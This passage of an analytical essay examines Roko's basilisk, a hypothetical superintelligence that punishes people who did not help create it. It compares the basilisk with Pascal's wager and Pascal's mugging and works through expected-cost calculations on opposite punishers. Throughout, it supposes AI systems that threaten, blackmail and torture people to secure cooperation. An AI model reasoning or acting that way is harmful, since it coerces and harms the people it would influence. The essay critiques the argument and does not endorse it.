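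These proposals are for agents that can rewrite their own goals or check each other's promises. The basilisk's target can do neither, so she can only yield or refuse.

### Whether a person can adopt the policy

People are bad at binding themselves by an act of will. Kokotajlo gives this as one reason why destructive commitments are rarer among humans than they might be among AI systems, which could alter their code. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and imagines how badly this could have gone if she had been able to commit to it. When he first learned about updateless reasoning, he resolved to follow it from then on, but he was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself to anything.

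A frightened person's vow to refuse is weak evidence about what she would do. A good predictor would look at her character, and if she would give in under pressure, her vow won't help her. Schwarz suggests a more natural way to become a refuser, without a new decision theory. A proud or vengeful person would rather be ruined together with a blackmailer than pay, so refusing is rational for her even under causal decision theory. Blackmailers who know her will avoid her just as they avoid someone who follows functional decision theory. Schwarz thinks evolution may have given people such feelings partly for this reason.

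A victim can sometimes deter a threat without being certain to refuse. Suppose that a victim of mechanical blackmail would refuse with probability p, and that the blackmailer knows p exactly. The blackmailer expects to gain $1,000(1 − p) and lose $1,000,000p, so she leaves the victim alone if p is above 1 in 1,001. Such a small chance of refusal is enough because carrying out the threat would ruin her. The basilisk's punisher loses only $10, so the target would have to refuse with a probability above 0.99 to deter it in the same way.

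Refusing to give in would be a lot to expect of someone facing a ransom demand, but refusing the basilisk is much easier. The victim of mechanical blackmail has to watch a deadline pass while a program is set to ruin her. The basilisk's target refuses by spending her money and time as if she had never heard of the argument. Nobody will demand an answer from her, and she has only her own worry to resist.

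## Weighing small probabilities and opposite threats

The earlier checks give the target reasons to doubt the basilisk argument, but they don't prove that the punisher is impossible. Suppose she gives one chance in ten that such a superintelligence will exist, one in ten that it could then harm her in a way that matters to her, and one in ten that it would then do so. The probability of a punisher that can and would punish her, q, is the product of these, or 1 in 1,000. In the running example, helping becomes worthwhile at almost exactly that probability. If she makes each chance one in five, q is 1 in 125, and helping is worthwhile by the same calculation.

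It can be sensible to guard against an unlikely danger, as people do when they insure their houses against fire. But insurers can estimate the expected loss from records of past fires and the value of the house. There are no records of punishments like the basilisk's, and anyone who retells the story can make the punishment as large as they like.

### Pascal's wager

In the best-known argument of this kind, the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal held that someone who can't tell whether God exists should still live as a believer. If God exists, she gains endless happiness, and if not, she loses only some worldly pleasures. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so believing has the higher expected value however unlikely it is that God exists. *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, an article on the science-writing blog Last Word on Nothing,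 calls such belief "a kind of eternal insurance policy" and stresses that an unbeliever who is wrong will go to hell.

The basilisk argument likewise requires a definite sacrifice now because of an enormous consequence that nobody can check. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* lists some differences from Pascal's wager. Pascal asked for a Christian life, while Roko's donors would have to give away all their spare income. Roko offered them no reward beyond escaping punishment, and the punishment he described was apparently finite. Praying doesn't affect whether God exists, but the donations would make the superintelligence more likely, so a frightened donor increases the danger she is trying to avoid.

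### The basilisk as implicit religion

The anthropologist Beth Singler examined this resemblance in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a study of implicit religion, meaning beliefs and practices that work like a religion in settings that people regard as secular. She compared the argument with older religious ones and looked at how people reacted to it. She did not debate whether it was valid, as she explained in *dont read this post*, an early summary of the work (Singler, 2016). Her sources include a copy of Roko's post, Yudkowsky's comments, press coverage and Reddit threads in which people explained how to defeat the basilisk.

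Singler concluded that expecting the "Singularity" to be a being with its own aims can count as implicit religion. She was interested in the tension between this expectation and the community's open atheism. LessWrong users wanted to perfect human rationality and treated religion as its opposite, yet some of them had produced an argument much like a theological one. She suggested that such communities are drawing a moral boundary between the religious and the secular.

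RationalWiki also compares the basilisk to the view, held by many Christian and Muslim theologians, that people who never hear of the true religion may be saved, while those who hear of it and reject it go to hell. In Roko's scenario, the AI similarly spares people who have never thought about existential risk.

Singler's study interprets texts and does not measure how many people felt threatened. RationalWiki reports a 2016 survey that asked current and former LessWrong users whether they had felt anxious about the basilisk. Of those who answered the question, 142 (8.8%) said they had, another 189 (11.8%) said they had but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said they had not. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not apply to other users.

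The resemblance to religion doesn't show that the basilisk argument is wrong, and Singler did not claim that it does. But philosophers have criticized Pascal's wager for centuries, and one of their main objections also applies to the basilisk.

### Many gods and many punishers

Pascal considered only one god. A different god might punish Christians, or might punish people who took up religion only because they calculated that they would benefit. Belief could then bring infinite loss as well as infinite gain. Philosophers call this the "many gods" objection. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky made a similar point in the original discussion of Roko's post, saying that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI. Roko himself wrote in 2020 that the basilisk fails for the same reason as Pascal's wager.

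One kind of opposite punisher would torture people who *did* help. RationalWiki's example is AM, the supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which blames humanity for its miserable existence, kills almost everyone and torments the five survivors. A machine like AM would have a particular grudge against people who donated to AI research. A different superintelligence might punish people who yield to threats, to make threats less profitable for its rivals. It would punish a donor who gave out of fear of the basilisk, but not one who gave because they thought the research was worthwhile. The blogger Ziz LaSota feared being tortured for trying to save the world, which is a fear of an opposite punisher.

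An opposite punisher that wants to influence people has the same difficulty as the basilisk, since nobody alive today can tell whether it would carry out its threat. But the objection requires only that opposite punishers be likely enough, compared with the basilisk, to change the result of the calculation.

Let q′ be the probability of an opposite punisher, which punishes everyone it judges to have helped. Suppose it is as accurate as the ordinary punisher and its punishment is as bad. If the target helps, her expected cost is now

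1,000 + q(1 − R) × 1,000,000 + q′R × 1,000,000.

If she doesn't help, it is

qR × 1,000,000 + q′(1 − R) × 1,000,000.

EDT favours helping when the second cost is larger, which happens when

(q − q′)(2R − 1) × 1,000,000 > 1,000.

With R = 0.99, the factor 2R − 1 is 0.98, so q must exceed q′ by more than about 0.00102, or 1 in 980. A causal theorist faces the same condition if both punishers would use records that her donation changes. The table shows the effect of an opposite punisher when q is 0.002.

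| Probability of an opposite punisher (q′) | Reduction in expected punishment from helping | Net gain from helping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,960 | 960 |
| 0.0005 | 1,470 | 470 |
| 0.001 | 980 | −20 |
| 0.002 | 0 | −1,000 |
| 0.004 | −1,960 | −2,960 |

The reason to help disappears here if an opposite punisher, one that punishes people for helping, is at least half as likely as the ordinary one. If its punishment were ten times worse, it would need to be only a twentieth as likely.

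The calculation depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not on their size. If q were 30% and q′ were 29.95%, the target would be in serious danger whether or not she helped. Helping would still be a bad bargain, because it would cost her 1,000 dollars and reduce her expected punishment by only 490.

### Whether the two probabilities cancel

A worried target can correctly reply that imagining an opposite punisher doesn't make it as likely as the original. It would be a strange coincidence if the two probabilities, q and q′, were exactly equal. But she needs evidence that they differ by enough to justify acting on the threat, and the amount she needs depends on how likely she thinks punishers of either kind are.

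If q and q′ add up to less than 0.00102, no evidence about which punisher is more likely can justify helping, because the difference between them can't be larger than their sum. If they add up to 0.002, the ordinary punisher has to be about three times as likely as the opposite one to justify helping. If they add up to 0.01, it has to be only about 1.23 times as likely, so a modest argument might be enough.

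The best argument that q is larger than q′ is that the builders of a superintelligence are among its helpers, so they would not knowingly build one that tortures helpers. They might build one that punishes people who did not help, as some governments punish people who refuse to fight in a war.

But builders who can decide whom their machine punishes can also decide that it punishes nobody, which is what Roko wanted. Most of them would have a reason to, since they would have friends and relatives who never gave money. If they can't control the machine, we can infer little from their wishes about what it will do. RationalWiki reports a related argument by the science-fiction writer Charles Stross that if a superintelligence develops by repeatedly improving itself from a simple "seed" AI, people alive today will have only a very indirect role in creating it. He thought that punishing them would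 be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee what her descendants would do. The builders can make q much larger than q′ only if they have enough control to choose the victims and are cruel enough to want some. Evidence of that would be ordinary facts about a project, such as how its leaders treat people who refuse to cooperate.

The basilisk is famous and its opposites aren't, but that seems a weak reason to give it more weight. A superintelligence might choose a famous threat because it could influence more people, but fame doesn't help anyone tell a punisher from a bluffer. Fame among people who don't know how to build a superintelligence is also unlikely to affect which one somebody eventually builds. And a superintelligence that wanted to discourage people from yielding to threats would have reason to start with the most famous threat.

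Competing projects weaken the case for helping in a different way. Suppose twenty projects are trying to build a superintelligence, and each result might punish everyone who didn't support that project. If the probabilities are equal and add up to 0.01, each is 0.0005. Giving 1,000 dollars to one project reduces the target's expected punishment by only 490 dollars, because the other nineteen superintelligences would still treat her as a non-helper. If they would punish a rival's donors more harshly than people who gave nothing, donating may leave her worse off even before she counts the money.

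A benevolent superintelligence could make q smaller without punishing anyone. In the 2010 comment that LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* reproduces, Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly AI would probably undo the effects of anything people did because of real blackmail. The blackmailer would then gain nothing from their help and would have no motive to threaten them. This protects the target only if the friendly AI exists alongside the blackmailer and can undo enough of what the blackmailer wanted. In Roko's post the punisher has no rivals, so the argument offers little protection there.

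The punisher may also have to fear being punished for carrying out its threat. RationalWiki argues that it couldn't prove it wasn't in a simulation run by a more powerful AI to test whether it would torture people. RationalWiki adds that it would be more logical for the punisher to conclude that it *was* in one, but this goes too far. The more powerful AI might equally want it to torture people, so the punisher, like its target, has to compare the probabilities of two opposite threats.

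### A punishment without limit

In all of these sums, the punishment is counted as a loss of $1,000,000. If the loss is L dollars instead, and R = 0.99, helping is worthwhile when q − q′ exceeds 1,000 ÷ (0.98L).

| Loss from the punishment (L) | Excess of q over q′ needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million dollars | 1 in 980 |
| 1 billion dollars | 1 in 980,000 |
| 1 trillion dollars | 1 in 980 million |

As L grows, the required difference approaches zero, so any excess of q over q′ eventually becomes enough reason to help, and an equal excess of q′ over q becomes an equally strong reason to refuse. Suppose L is a trillion dollars and the target puts q at 0.002 and q′ at 0.001999. Helping reduces her expected punishment by 980,000 dollars. If she raises her estimate of q′ to 0.002001, helping increases it by the same amount. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to six decimal places, so her decision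 would depend on the errors in her guesses.

An infinite punishment removes even this uncertain guidance. If both punishers threaten infinite harm, helping and refusing both have infinite expected harm, even if q is a trillion times larger than q′. The many-gods objection is therefore especially damaging to Pascal's wager, which depends on an infinite reward. If the punishment is enormous but finite, the target can still insist that q is slightly larger than q′.

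### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky described the problem of finite but enormous stakes in 2007 and named it Pascal's mugging. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27 and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. A third arrow gives a tower of powers containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and a fourth gives a far larger number.

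The threat is absurd, but its probability may not be small enough to offset the number of victims. Yudkowsky considered a mind that used Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the rule that simpler explanations are more likely. It gives a hypothesis a starting probability of about 2 to the power of −n, where n is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding another arrow to the number takes only a few more bits, so the probability falls modestly while the number of victims grows by a factor too large to write out. A mind that multiplied the probability by the number of victims would hand over the money. Yudkowsky said he would rather doubt his understanding of rationality than pay, but he had no satisfactory solution. He worried about an AI that would do this calculation without a person's urge to dismiss the threat.

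The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money the next day. Pascal doubts it. The mugger replies that a 2,000-fold return would be worth accepting even if there were only one chance in 1,000 that he was honest. Pascal answers that such a large return is even less likely, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. When it reaches a thousand quadrillion happy days of life, Pascal gives him the wallet. The argument needs no infinite reward, and the mugger could use it on Pascal again the next day.

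Roko reasoned this way. RationalWiki quotes his reply to someone who thought that even one in a billion was too high a probability for his AI. Roko asked why the probability should be so small, then argued that the stakes, which he put at 10⁵⁰ lives, could outweigh it anyway. One billionth of 10⁵⁰ lives is still 10⁴¹ lives. He was apparently counting lives that a lower risk of extinction might save, not the suffering of the people punished. Saving those lives would also be the superintelligence's reason for threatening people.

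The philosopher Bradley Monton later described a moral version of the mugging that resembles this reasoning. A stranger hands you a baby and says that torturing it will spare a huge number of creatures in a distant galaxy from suffering. If the probability that he is right stays the same however many creatures he mentions, then torturing the baby will have the higher expected value once the number is large enough.

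Defenders of the basilisk can object that comparing it with a mugging is unfair, because many people expect a superintelligence to exist, whereas magic powers from outside the universe are absurd. The objection has some force. If the target had good evidence that q exceeded q′ by one in a hundred, and the punishment was as bad as losing $1,000,000, she would face an ordinary risk and should treat it as one. The argument becomes a mugging when someone responds to a low estimate of q by making the torture longer. The basilisk is weaker than the mugging in one respect, since the mugger actually communicates his threat to the victim.

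### Limiting what an enormous threat can do

Philosophers and others have proposed several ways to resist the mugging, and each has a cost.

One is to put a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be. If nothing can count for more than a loss of a billion dollars, the target can ignore the punisher, however long the torture, whenever q − q′ is below about one in a million. The size of the limit is arbitrary, though, and harms close to it stop mattering as they should. Suppose we replace the loss L with

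L × B ÷ (L + B),

where B is the limit of one billion. A loss of one billion then counts as 500 million, and a loss of one trillion counts as about 999 million. A torture a thousand times longer is treated as only about twice as bad. This may be reasonable for harm to a single person, since there might be a limit to how badly one life can go. It is harder to accept when the harm grows by adding more victims, each of whom suffers just as much as the first.

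A different approach is to assign larger threats a lower probability. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a version of this in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so a person should assign a probability of roughly 1/N to being one of them. The probability then falls as fast as the number of victims rises. The charity researcher Holden Karnofsky argued along related lines in 2011 that we should trust an estimate less when it is both extraordinary and poorly supported.

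If q − q′ is 1 in 1,000 for a loss of $1,000,000 and falls in proportion as the loss grows, helping always reduces the expected punishment by $980, so it is never worth spending $1,000 to help. Longer tortures are probably less likely, because they take more of the punisher's resources, but the probability may not fall fast enough to offset the greater harm. If a torture a thousand times worse is only ten times less likely, the expected harm grows a hundredfold. Hanson's penalty is also designed for threats to many people, and the basilisk may threaten only one.

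Yudkowsky pointed out a serious problem with the penalty. It would require people to reject any theory that implied they could affect an enormous number of others, even when the evidence for it would normally be overwhelming. If a discovery implied that one person could save 10³⁰ future lives, she would need evidence favouring it by around 10³⁰ to 1 before taking it seriously.

The simplest answer is to ignore very small probabilities, such as by treating anything below one in a million as zero. This lets a target dismiss the mugger's threat, but it doesn't help her if she thinks q and q′ differ by 1 in 500. It can also lead her to ignore risks that add up. If a short drive carries a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal crash, she would never wear a seat belt, though the chance of dying over 50,000 such drives is about 1 in 200. The result may also depend on how she describes a risk. She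 could divide a 1-in-1,000 chance of punishment among 10,000 possible designs for the punisher, each with a chance of one in ten million, and then ignore them all.

Giving up all of these limits doesn't restore the case for helping. Peter de Blanc showed in 2007 that expected utilities fail to converge for a broad class of agents that use Solomonoff-style probabilities and set no limit on value. Each act has infinitely many possible outcomes, and as they become less likely, their stakes grow too fast for the sum to settle on a value. Such an agent can't rank helping above refusing, because neither act has a defined expected value.

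### One punisher and an enormous harm

The usual mistake is to multiply a small probability by an enormous harm while considering only one possible punisher. A reader hears about billions of years of torture, grants a one-in-a-billion chance that the story is true, and concludes that she has to donate. She has counted a huge possible harm from refusing but no comparable harm from donating. Yudkowsky calls a related error "privileging the hypothesis", which means giving one possibility special attention before having evidence that singles it out.

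If she lets remote possibilities of enormous harm guide her, she has to include the machines that punish helpers and those that punish people who yield. She also has to consider what else the 1,000 dollars could do. There is a tiny chance it would help prevent a pandemic that would otherwise wipe out humanity. RationalWiki similarly argues that more probable hypotheses should come first, because they will usually have larger effects on the total.

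RationalWiki also argues that the basilisk is just one of an astronomical number of possible AIs and is therefore too improbable to think about. But this argument would rule out worrying about any future machine, because any exact description of one is extremely improbable. The target doesn't need to predict the machine's exact design, because she is worried about the whole class of superintelligences that would punish her for not helping. A class can be fairly likely even when each of its members is not. She needs to compare this class with the class that would punish her for helping.
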